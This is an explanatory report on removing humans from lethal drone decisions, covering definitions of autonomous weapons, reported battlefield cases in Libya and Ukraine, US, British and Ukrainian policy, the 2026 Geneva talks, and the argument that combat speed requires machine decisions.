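# Taking humans out of lethal drone decisions: speed, soldier protection and psychological harm

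## What does it mean to take the human out of the loop?

Armed drones are uncrewed aircraft that carry weapons. For most of their history, remote crews have flown them by radio or satellite link and decided when to fire, which is why air forces call them remotely piloted aircraft. Cheap sensors and image-recognition software now let a drone select and attack a target without a crew approving the strike. Military planners, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether armed forces should allow this. Supporters argue that combat has become too fast for people, and that autonomy keeps a state's own soldiers alive and spares them the psychological harm of killing. Critics doubt that software can make the judgements the law of war requires, and ask who would be held responsible for a wrongful death.

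The "loop" is the sequence of decisions that leads to an attack. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks unless a supervising person stops it. With the human out of the loop, the machine selects and attacks a target, and no person can approve or stop the attack. These labels are informal, and states have never agreed on them as legal categories, according to an Outlook India explainer on AI-enabled drones. The phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in American policy while the 2012 rules were in force, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Officials and lawyers mostly use the term "autonomous weapon" instead.

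### Two definitions of an autonomous weapon

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which binds the US armed forces, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". To engage a target is to use force against it. The 2012 version said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that "human" had been removed, but the change matters little because the directive still defines an operator as a person. In June 2026, the president ordered an update of the directive within 90 days in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), so the definition quoted here is the 2023 one.

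The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, uses almost the same words. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. As the ICRC describes it, a person activates the weapon, and its sensors then measure heat, shape, movement, speed or some other signal. The weapon strikes when the readings match a generalised "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The ICRC concludes that the user does not choose or even know the specific target, or precisely when and where the force will fall.

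The two definitions differ on mines and some missiles. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, because a mine explodes when something triggers its sensor and nobody has chosen the victim. The U.S. directive excludes mines. It also has a second class, semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The U.S. Department of Defense includes in this class some missiles that find their target only after launch, provided the crew's procedures maximize the likelihood that nothing else is in the seeker's view. The ICRC has no such class. It defines autonomous weapons by what triggers the force, so a missile that strikes whatever fits a profile could qualify regardless of what the crew expected to be there.

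This difference comes partly from the texts' purposes. The directive determines which weapons need senior officials' approval before they are developed and fielded, while the ICRC wants states to agree on a treaty and has reason to include a wide range of weapons.

Both the directive and the ICRC treat a weapon with a human on the loop as an autonomous weapon, a point that public discussion often misses. The directive expressly includes "operator-supervised" systems, whose operators can override them. The ICRC notes that almost all autonomous weapons now in use are supervised by a human operator who can intervene, and many are defensive guns that shoot down incoming missiles. An army that has autonomous weapons has therefore not necessarily taken people out of the loop.

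### One strike, run three times

US targeting doctrine divides an attack on a fleeting target into six steps, known together as the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose an army sends a drone to destroy a mobile enemy missile launcher hidden near a village. Finding the launcher means noticing something worth a closer look, perhaps a warm shape under trees. Fixing it means establishing where it is and that it is a launcher, not a farm lorry. Tracking keeps it in view if it moves. Targeting here means deciding whether and how to attack, which includes choosing a weapon, checking who else is nearby and whether the rules permit an attack, and giving or withholding approval. Engaging is the attack itself. Assessing means looking at the result and deciding whether to strike again.

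| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Crew or software spots the warm shape; the crew decides whether to look closer | Software searches and flags the shape; a supervisor watches | Software searches an area that a commander set before launch |
| Fix | The crew decides that it is a launcher, perhaps on the software's suggestion | Software classifies it as a launcher; the supervisor can overrule | Software classifies it by comparison with a stored profile |
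| Track | Software follows it; the crew can break off | Software follows it; the supervisor can break off | Software follows it |
| Target | A person weighs the danger to the villagers and approves or refuses | Software chooses the launcher; the supervisor has a limited time to object | Software chooses the launcher; any human judgement about the villagers dates from before launch |
| Engage | The drone attacks on a person's command | The drone attacks unless the supervisor stops it | The drone attacks |
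| Assess | The crew judges the damage and decides on a second strike | Software reports the damage and may resume the search; the supervisor can end the mission | Software judges the damage, if the drone survives; people learn the result afterwards |

Software can do much of the finding, fixing and tracking in every column. The arrangements differ at the fourth step, in what happens when the human doesn't respond. If the radio link fails while a crew is in the loop, no approval arrives and the drone does not attack the launcher. If it fails while a supervisor is on the loop, the attack goes ahead unless the designers have built the drone to break off when it loses contact. Supervision also needs time. A supervisor with two seconds to look at a screen formally has a veto but hardly any chance to use it. Approval can also be a formality, because people are prone to automation bias, the tendency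 to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough.

When humans are out of the loop, they still choose the drone, the search area, the hours of operation and the kind of object to attack, but they do so earlier. The ICRC concludes from this that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation, and that the commander must judge then whether every strike that could follow would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. In the example, the commander would have to allow for a school bus that pulls up beside the launcher forty minutes after take-off.

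Military writers often describe the same events with the OODA cycle (observe, orient, decide, act), which John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, developed from his study of fighter combat. Observing corresponds roughly to finding and tracking, orienting to fixing, deciding to the "target" step and acting to engaging. Assessment then supplies the next observation, and this repetition is what people mean by a "kill loop". The kill chain lists the work that one attack requires, whereas Boyd was describing a contest in which each side reacts to the other. A pilot who gets through the cycle faster changes the situation before the opponent has understood it, and the argument from speed for autonomous weapons rests on that idea. Boyd gave most weight to orientation, which meant interpreting what one sees in light of experience and the wider situation, and software that labels a shape "launcher" does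 a small part of that work.

### Four functions that all get called autonomous

News reports call at least four kinds of software "autonomous", but only one of them makes a weapon autonomous under either definition.

Navigation software guides the drone to a place and may compare camera images with a stored map when jamming blocks satellite signals. Outlook India pointed out that a drone that resists jamming in this way may still need an operator to choose and approve its target.

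Terminal guidance steers a drone over the last stretch to a target that a person has already chosen. Ukraine's defence ministry has described interceptors that complete the pursuit without further steering once the operator has selected an incoming attack drone and given the command. The American directive lists terminal guidance among the functions of semi-autonomous weapons, and the ICRC also holds that "locking on" to a pre-defined target does not by itself make a weapon autonomous.

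Target recommendation happens away from the weapon. Software searches imagery or intercepted communications and proposes targets, which a person accepts or rejects. The ICRC calls such tools decision support systems and treats them as a separate subject.

The function that matters is target selection, in which software determines which object the weapon will attack. *Target Selection by Machines*, from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, describes selection without human intervention as the core of the definition of autonomous weapons, and notes that the meaning of "select" has received little attention. A group of government experts has been drafting a definition under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty. In November 2026, states gave the group two more years to work out an international instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress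 on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). One draft covered weapons that can "select and engage" a target. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* recorded a long dispute among diplomats over whether to add "identify", and the word appears in the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025). The wording matters because each added verb is a further condition that a weapon has to meet to fall under the definition, and a device that fires at any source of heat arguably selects a target without identifying anything.

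Terminal guidance can be hard to distinguish from target selection in use. Suppose an operator marks one tank, the link drops, a second tank crosses in front of the first, and the software locks on to the second. The designers built the software for terminal guidance and a person chose the target, but the software's error determined which crew died.

### Control as a matter of degree

A person can also choose the area and the class of target and leave the machine to choose the particular object. Operators reportedly did this in July 2026, when they directed a Russian drone to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and its software appears to have picked out the propane tanks. The U.S. Department of Defense treats a weapon as autonomous when the operator chooses only a class of target, rather than a specific target or target group. An operator who picks a particular formation of enemy tanks has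 chosen a specific group. But a drone ordered to attack any tank of a certain model in a given square is autonomous, even though a person chose both the model and the square. The UN draft likewise counts a weapon as autonomous even when a human operator sets the parameters of the target.

The term "out of the loop" covers very different cases. The software has almost no choice of target if it searches a square two hundred metres wide, containing one vehicle, for five minutes. The commander leaves it a great deal to decide if the square is forty kilometres wide and the drone searches all day.

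Campaigners and many governments say that people should keep "meaningful human control", but the phrase has no agreed definition. The American directive sets a looser standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require anyone to approve each strike. Tan (2026) complained in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, so it is unsurprising that the standard for controlling them is also vague.

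In 2020, the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute made the most practical attempt to define human control. According to Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, they proposed combining limits on the weapon, such as the types of target it may attack and how long it may operate, with controls on its surroundings, such as barriers that keep civilians away, and supervision by people who can intervene. Grounded Curiosity adds that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control during use. It also says that armies may have to run such weapons at human speed, which would be hard to accept for anyone who wants autonomy because people are too slow.

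### The rules of war

Philosophers in the just-war tradition judge the decision to go to war (*jus ad bellum*) separately from conduct during the war (*jus in bello*). The first judgment depends on whether a state has a just cause, whether force is a last resort, and whether the good it can expect outweighs the harm. The second depends on whom soldiers attack and by what means. A state that has the right to repel an invasion may still act wrongly by bombing civilians. Likewise, a more accurate drone could help an invader keep to military targets, but it would not give the invader the right to start the war.

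International humanitarian law governs conduct in war, and three of its rules matter most for drones. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, and to spare civilians as well as soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage. (In the first just-war question, proportionality applies instead to the war as a whole.) Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to protect civilians, such as verifying the target and calling off the attack if circumstances change.

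Distinction is easier for some targets than for others. A warship or a military radar is a military objective by its nature and will still be one an hour after the weapon is launched. A house becomes one only while somebody uses it for military purposes. People are harder still to classify. In an example from the ICRC, one soldier lays down a weapon and raises his hands, while another is about to shoulder a weapon and fire. The law protects only the first, but their movements may look alike to a sensor. The ICRC concludes that using autonomous weapons against people is difficult, if not impossible, to reconcile with the rule of distinction. This is a legal opinion, not settled law, and it depends partly on what sensors can tell apart.

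### PTSD and moral injury

The claim that autonomy spares soldiers psychological harm conflates two conditions. One is post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a psychiatric diagnosis that requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence, followed by more than a month of intrusive memories, avoidance of reminders, low mood or distorted beliefs, and heightened alertness. The patient need not have been in danger. Under the American diagnostic manual, repeated exposure to gruesome details through a screen counts if it is part of a person's work, so drone crews can qualify.

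Moral injury is lasting distress from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's own moral beliefs. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay brought the term into use in the 1990s through his work with American veterans of Vietnam. He stressed betrayal by commanders, while later researchers put more weight on the soldier's own acts. Moral injury is not a psychiatric diagnosis. Its main emotions are guilt, shame and anger, whereas fear is often central to PTSD. A person may have either condition or both. For example, a soldier who survives a bombardment may develop PTSD without feeling guilty, and a drone operator who kills a child by mistake from a base thousands of kilometres away may suffer moral injury without feeling afraid. Therapy that teaches patients that the danger has passed does little to help someone who believes, perhaps correctly, that he did wrong.

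## How far have armed forces gone, and what do their rules allow?

Weapons that pick their own targets predate the current debate. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, searches an area for enemy radar emissions and destroys the transmitter. Tan thinks it arguably met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. Harpy attacks only radars, so it raises few difficulties about telling soldiers from civilians. The cases reported since 2020 are harder because the targets include retreating fighters, a truck and a petrol station.

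These attacks are also hard to verify. Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge University, pointed out in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that a drone attacking without a data link may leave no operator's log or video. Public knowledge of the attacks therefore depends on a United Nations report, one drone maker's account, a former minister's remarks, and wreckage that Ukrainian officials collected.

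### Libya, 2020

The earliest claim concerns the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone that Libyan government forces used in the country's civil war. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described its possible use as an autonomous weapon. Tan writes that the drones located and attacked supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator, and that some analysts concluded the Kargu-2 had been fully autonomous. STM, the manufacturer, disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes.

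The claim that the drone chose its own target rests mainly on the missing data link, which is weak evidence. If the link was down, nobody could have called off the attack, but an operator might have marked the convoy before the link ended and left the drone to finish the approach, which would be terminal guidance. Only the drone's software and settings could show whether the operator or the drone chose the target. Libya may have been the first case of a machine choosing human targets, but the evidence does not establish it.

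### Ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar, 2024

In June 2026, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described a much clearer case to *New Scientist* at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Around mid-2024, he said, Ukrainian forces sent ten small four-rotor drones to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, set to "Terminator mode". According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), the drones had no connection to anyone on the ground and sent back no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Crews later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

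By this account, people chose the place and time and left everything else to the software. Kokhanovskyy described nothing that would have let a drone recognise a soldier who was surrendering or badly wounded.

His story is better evidence than the Libyan report in one respect, because he is on the side that used the weapon and says openly that no person took part in the final decision. But he is a single witness who sells drones, and Small Wars Journal notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to. The count of victims is also uncertain. The crews inspected the ground afterwards, but this was one of the most heavily contested sectors of the front, and other weapons could have caused some of the damage.

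About two soldiers and a truck is a modest result for ten drones, and the article presents the mission as a one-off. One academic who spoke to *New Scientist* inferred that the attack must have shown the military value of keeping humans in the loop. This is a guess about why nobody repeated the attack, and Ukraine's own rules, described below, could explain that equally well.

### Russia's V2U

The V2U is a loitering munition, a drone that flies over an area until it finds a target and then crashes into it. Ukrainian intelligence has called it autonomous, and Tan writes that it can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator at any stage. Russia has used it in combat since February 2025. Ukraine's military intelligence agency took one apart that June and found a Jetson Orin inside, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians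 in Ukraine*. The Jetson Orin is a small computer made by the American company Nvidia that can run image-recognition software on board the drone.

Experts have not settled how to classify Russia's V2U drone. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but they later write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. These statements are consistent only if they refer to different things. Bondar and Mande use end-to-end autonomy to mean that a drone can receive a goal, plan its own route, navigate without satellite signals, identify a target and decide how to strike it. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon is much easier to meet, since the weapon need only select and engage a target without further human intervention. The V2U could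 meet the Pentagon's definition without having end-to-end autonomy.

The computer is good evidence of what the V2U can do, but it is little help in judging how often Russian units have let the drone choose its own target, because the same hardware can also guide a drone to a target that a person picked.

### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

The best-documented case involves the Molniya, a fixed-wing drone that Russia mass-produces. On 6 July 2026, one exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider named them as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. *The New York Times* published an investigation on 24 August. The many reports that followed retell that investigation and do not independently confirm it.

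Meduza (2026), a Russian news site, summarised the evidence behind the Ukrainian investigators' conclusion. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. About six of them flew together, and none transmitted a radio signal. Each carried a Jetson Orin computer, whose contents the investigators could read because the Russians had not encrypted it. They found images of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera's view to stay on course, and code showing which kinds of object it had been trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own. The company told Tom's Hardware that it does not offer them in Russia and cannot track them after sale.

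Russian operators seem to have chosen the petrol station and programmed the drone to fly there, leaving the software to pick out an object at the station, such as a propane tank, and dive on it. Before it reached the station, the drone flew too low, hit the wall of a block of flats and exploded close to people sheltering beneath it.

So the three people died because the drone flew badly, not because the software selected them or the building. A pilot watching the camera might have steered round the building, which is a reason to blame the lack of a pilot, although pilots also crash drones. The more important choice came before launch, when people sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city, where it would have blown up a propane tank if the software had worked perfectly.

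The evidence has two weaknesses. All of it passed through Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in publicising Russian killer robots. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians also does not appear in the article, and the officials instead showed reporters two other drones that had failed to explode fully. But the investigators had several similar drones to compare, Nvidia identified the hardware, and Ukraine had found wreckage of the same kind before the attack. The city's defenders are also acting on the finding and have propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image-recognition software.

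It is almost certain that nobody could steer or stop these drones in flight, but how much the software decided is debatable. Bondar told *The New York Times* that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. Arguably, though, the Russians had already selected the petrol station as the target and the software chose only which part of it to hit, which would make the Molniya similar to a guided missile that can pick out details. Bondar's description is better if the operators did not know which object the drone would attack, or whether it would find a tank at all. The code lists several kinds of target, which suggests that they did not know.

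Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as Ukraine's defence minister, told *The New York Times* that Ukrainian forces were also testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Tom's Hardware reported that the targets were fuel storage and military equipment, and Meduza reported that no deaths were known. Fedorov's statement is good evidence that the tests took place, because he had been in a position to know and Ukraine had little reason to invent such an admission. It does not show how often the software chose correctly.

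These remain exceptions. Meduza notes that both armies have so far used machine vision on a large scale only for the last stage of an attack, after an operator has chosen the target.

### The American directive

The United States does not ban autonomous weapons. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon can approve one that passes a required process of review and testing. The 2023 revision expanded the directive from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a full-page flowchart of the decisions officials must work through, and a working group to oversee the process. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense thought these additions would help developers, since the revision imposed no major new limits. Human Rights Watch accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a process but called the directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks.

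The central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is deliberately vague. American diplomats said at the UN in 2016 that the right amount of judgment depends on the setting in which a weapon operates. Tan reads the directive to mean that American forces currently have no authority to deploy a fully autonomous offensive weapon, and he knows of no report that they have done so. But he says the Pentagon had never directly stated that it was not deploying them.

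Policy often limits the autonomy of these weapons more than engineering does. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out an entire mission by itself, though an operator may intervene. But an operator has to approve each attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. Tan concludes that users are operating a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. The Pentagon could reverse that choice without redesigning the aircraft.

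A weapon may also change class during a mission. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. The swarm counts as semi-autonomous because the formation is a "specific target group". If the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives and the drones hunt for them one by one, it is unclear under the directive whether the commander's original choice still covers each attack.

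### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to attack. It did not publish the text, but Bloomberg News gained access to it and reported the changes that June, in an article that NDTV carried.

A new chapter on the future of targeting predicts a shift from systems in which a person initiates actions to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", an arrangement known as a human on the loop. The chapter also says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

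Elsewhere the doctrine is more cautious. It warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. It says AI-enhanced decisions call for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but supplies none. The new edition also has more on reducing civilian harm. It appeared weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab.

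Bloomberg's reporters read the doctrine, so there is little reason to doubt its wording. But its chapter about the future does not authorise anyone to field a weapon, which the directive still governs. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Tan had found no such direct denial. The official's statement is compatible with the doctrine because it described present practice. Still, the Pentagon's planners now treat human approval of each strike as a practice that American forces may eventually abandon.

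### The June 2026 memorandum and the missing update

The president's memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. It contains little about what the new version should say. The update must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and must fit the memorandum's broader policy of speeding up the military's use of AI and removing unnecessary barriers to deployment.

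The same policy requires military AI to be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. A supervisor on the loop would satisfy that definition. An officer who reviewed the results of one autonomous mission before authorising the next arguably would too. The president neither required a person to approve each strike nor instructed the Pentagon to drop human approval.

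The deadline passed on 3 September, and as of early December 2026 the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update. Officials may have missed the deadline, or finished the text and kept it internal, as they did with the targeting doctrine. The 2023 directive remains the latest public version of the American rule, and what a new version would allow is unknown.

Outside experts have proposed changes. Bondar and Mande, in CSIS's paper, want the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the software that commands drones as well as the drones themselves, which would bring that software under the directive's reviews. They argue that such software will soon be able to assign targets and order strikes without an operator, and that a rule covering only the aircraft would leave out the system making the decision. Tan wants the Pentagon to state how narrow a "specific target group" must be.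 Mako, in Small Wars Journal, asks for explicit guidance on when commanders may take humans out of the loop. He fears that units under pressure will otherwise make the change themselves, perhaps through a software update, before anyone in Washington has approved it.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced on 30 September 2026 that he intended to create an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the timetable of the planning team, Project Agincourt, requires the Pentagon to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and the command to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027.

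Vincent reports that a new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create one himself and notify Congress within 60 days. It adds that the Senate must confirm the commander and that the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee has drafted a rival version, a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line.

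Hegseth's team described the mission as building and sustaining affordable uncrewed systems in large numbers. Despite the word "autonomous" in the name, these include drones whose crews approve every attack, and the published plan does not change who authorises a strike.

Large drone fleets give armed forces a reason to reduce the human role in lethal decisions. Bondar and Mande estimate that a typical strike with one small drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, including a pilot, a sensor operator, an engineer and a commander. The Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for its autonomous warfare group for fiscal year 2027, up from the $225 million the group started with. An armed force that buys drones on that scale will have to train many crews or let each crew handle more aircraft, which leaves less time for each decision.

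### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, an American AI company, supplies models that the Pentagon runs on classified networks. In February 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over fully autonomous weapons, among other subjects. NDTV reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI is not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. In the June memorandum, the president ordered agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his AI policy. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) interprets the order as covering companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

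### Ukraine and Britain

Ukraine officially requires a human to make the final decision to strike, but English-language accounts differ on what the rule covers. Small Wars Journal describes a ban on using AI in the final stage of intercepting a target, which, taken literally, would outlaw the terminal guidance that Ukrainian drones use every day. Tom's Hardware describes a narrower ban, on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people, which fits Ukrainian practice much better.

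The narrower version would allow the tests in Crimea, where the reported targets were fuel and equipment. It would have prohibited the "Terminator mode" attack if the rule was already in force in 2024. The ban may not last, as other officials at the event where Kokhanovskyy spoke indicated that the government was discussing with defence companies how to relax it. CSIS sees no ethical or regulatory limits holding back Russia's development of the V2U.

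British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets since 2022. The Ministry of Defence has also said it has "no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon". Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reports that the ministry was still saying this in January 2026, when it signed up 26 companies for AI targeting software.

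In May 2026, Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the *Financial Times* that commanders must be able to remove the human from the process when necessary, because Britain's adversaries will not accept the same constraints. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that officials were considering ending the requirement that humans always choose targets. But according to in.gr's Greek account of the interview, *Το αμφιλεγόμενο σχέδιο του βρετανικού στρατού για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), Carns denied any conflict with government policy. He can make that claim because of how the 2022 policy is worded. If officials may decide that setting the search area before launch is enough human involvement in some contexts, they can take the human out of the loop without changing the policy.

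UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development* reports that after the November conference, the defence minister Luke Pollard repeated that weapons which detect, select and engage targets must involve people in a way that suits the context. Britain has therefore not formally changed its policy, although one of its ministers has publicly argued for using the flexibility it allows.

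### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held a review conference, which takes place every five years, in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Their group of experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons but had not decided whether it should be binding.

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2026), with fellow campaigners Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention uses protocols to add rules on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers.

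Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports the conference president's explanation that some delegations refused to accept "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop" as a compromise. States can spend two years developing a text without agreeing that it will be binding.

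Opponents of a treaty argue that international humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, like all other weapons, and that new obligations are unnecessary. Mako adds that adversaries might ignore or evade a total ban, and he would prefer international standards on testing and accountability. He also thinks the major powers want to keep their freedom of action and their military edge. Supporters of a treaty accept that existing law applies, but they want specific rules because they think the general ones leave too much to each army's interpretation. The International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Anews reported that it regretted the outcome as a missed opportunity.

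The new mandate covers 2027 and 2028. It requires the expert group to continue developing an instrument, to consider how existing law applies to autonomous weapons and what measures would implement it, and to examine whether that law needs codifying or extending. In 2028, the group must recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to Anews. In the meantime, no state has to give up a weapon, pause a programme or disclose how its drones choose targets, because the agreement creates no new restrictions, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

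Supporters of a treaty could also pursue one through the UN General Assembly, where no single country could veto negotiations. Stop Killer Robots has named the Assembly as an alternative forum, and in October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in one of its committees that called for negotiating an instrument. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the United States and Russia could stay out. If supporters remain within the convention, even a recommendation for a binding protocol in 2028 would need the consent of the governments that resisted one in 2026.

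## Does the speed of combat require machines to decide?

Officials who want autonomous weapons often start from speed. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national-security website, makes the argument most clearly, using Boyd's cycle. AI can shrink observing and orienting to almost nothing, but as long as a person has to make the decision, the whole cycle runs at human speed. An enemy who removes that person could be orders of magnitude faster. In its strong form, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

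1. The side that completes its kill chain first wins.
2. Human approval is the slowest step in the chain.
3. Adversaries will drop human approval.
4. Therefore we must drop it too, or lose.

The Cipher Brief piece is more cautious. Its figures come from computer security, where the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack exploiting it fell from a year around 2021 to less than a day in 2026, according to an industry tracker. A person who reviews every repair may well be too slow for that. But defenders can reverse a bad software repair, but not a killing, and a drone needs time to fly to its target whether a person or a machine approves the strike. The piece says that autonomous killing raises "questions we are not ready to answer" and limits its argument to particular decisions in particular settings. The Pentagon's April 2026 doctrine goes further, saying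 that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems.

### Does the faster side win?

In a duel, the speed of combat often does require machines to decide. When two artillery batteries are searching for each other, the one that finds and hits the other first survives. A missile launcher that fires and drives away gives its pursuers a few minutes to strike. The enemy also hunts small drone crews. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study based on dozens of interviews, notes that faster strikes leave the enemy less time to find the crew and hit back.

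In much of the drone war in Ukraine, however, the two sides are not racing to fire first. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, credit Ukraine's gains in 2026 largely to the number of its drones, their longer range, and strikes on radar sites, jammers and supply routes. Many such targets would still be there an hour later. For attacks deep inside Russia, preparation takes far longer than approval. One operator of the Lyutyi, a long-range Ukrainian drone, told CSIS that he receives a minute-by-minute plan of 15 to 20 pages for a target more than 1,250 km away. Saving a few seconds on the decision would make no difference to that mission.

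### When is approval the slowest step?

In an ordinary drone attack, the flight takes much longer than human approval. A drone travelling at 30 metres a second needs about five and a half minutes to cover 10 km. If a person then takes eight seconds to confirm the target, the attack takes about 2% longer.

Software that guides a drone's final approach can save much more time, by reducing misses, than removing human approval would. CSIS found that a successful attack could take eight or nine manually flown drones, but only one or two with this software. If a single crew flew the drones one after another over 10 km, the software would save more than half an hour, and a person would still choose the target.

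Human approval becomes the slowest step when many objects arrive together with little warning. If ten drones approach a base at 30 metres a second and its sensors detect them at 600 metres, the defenders have 20 seconds to respond. If each confirmation takes eight seconds, one operator can approve attacks on only two drones before the rest arrive. These numbers are illustrative. The number of attacks an operator can approve in time depends on the drones' speed, the distance at which they are detected and the time each confirmation takes.

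| Detection range | Warning time | Cleared by one operator | Cleared by two operators | Cleared by five operators | Cleared with one approval for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 7 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 600 m | 20 seconds | 2 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,200 m | 40 seconds | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2,400 m | 80 seconds | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A drone covers 240 metres during one confirmation, so each operator can confirm one drone for every 240 metres of warning. With less than 240 metres of warning, even a single approval for the whole group comes too late. With more, the defenders can gain time through better sensors, more operators or group approval.

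Suppose the gun also takes three seconds to aim at each drone and shoot it down. With detection at 600 metres, one gun that fires without approval stops six of the ten drones. If an operator first spends eight seconds approving the whole group, it stops four, and if the operator approves each drone separately, it stops two. Approval therefore lets more drones through, but four get through even without it because the gun is too slow. Two guns with group approval would stop eight, more than one gun with no approval, and two guns with no approval would stop all ten.

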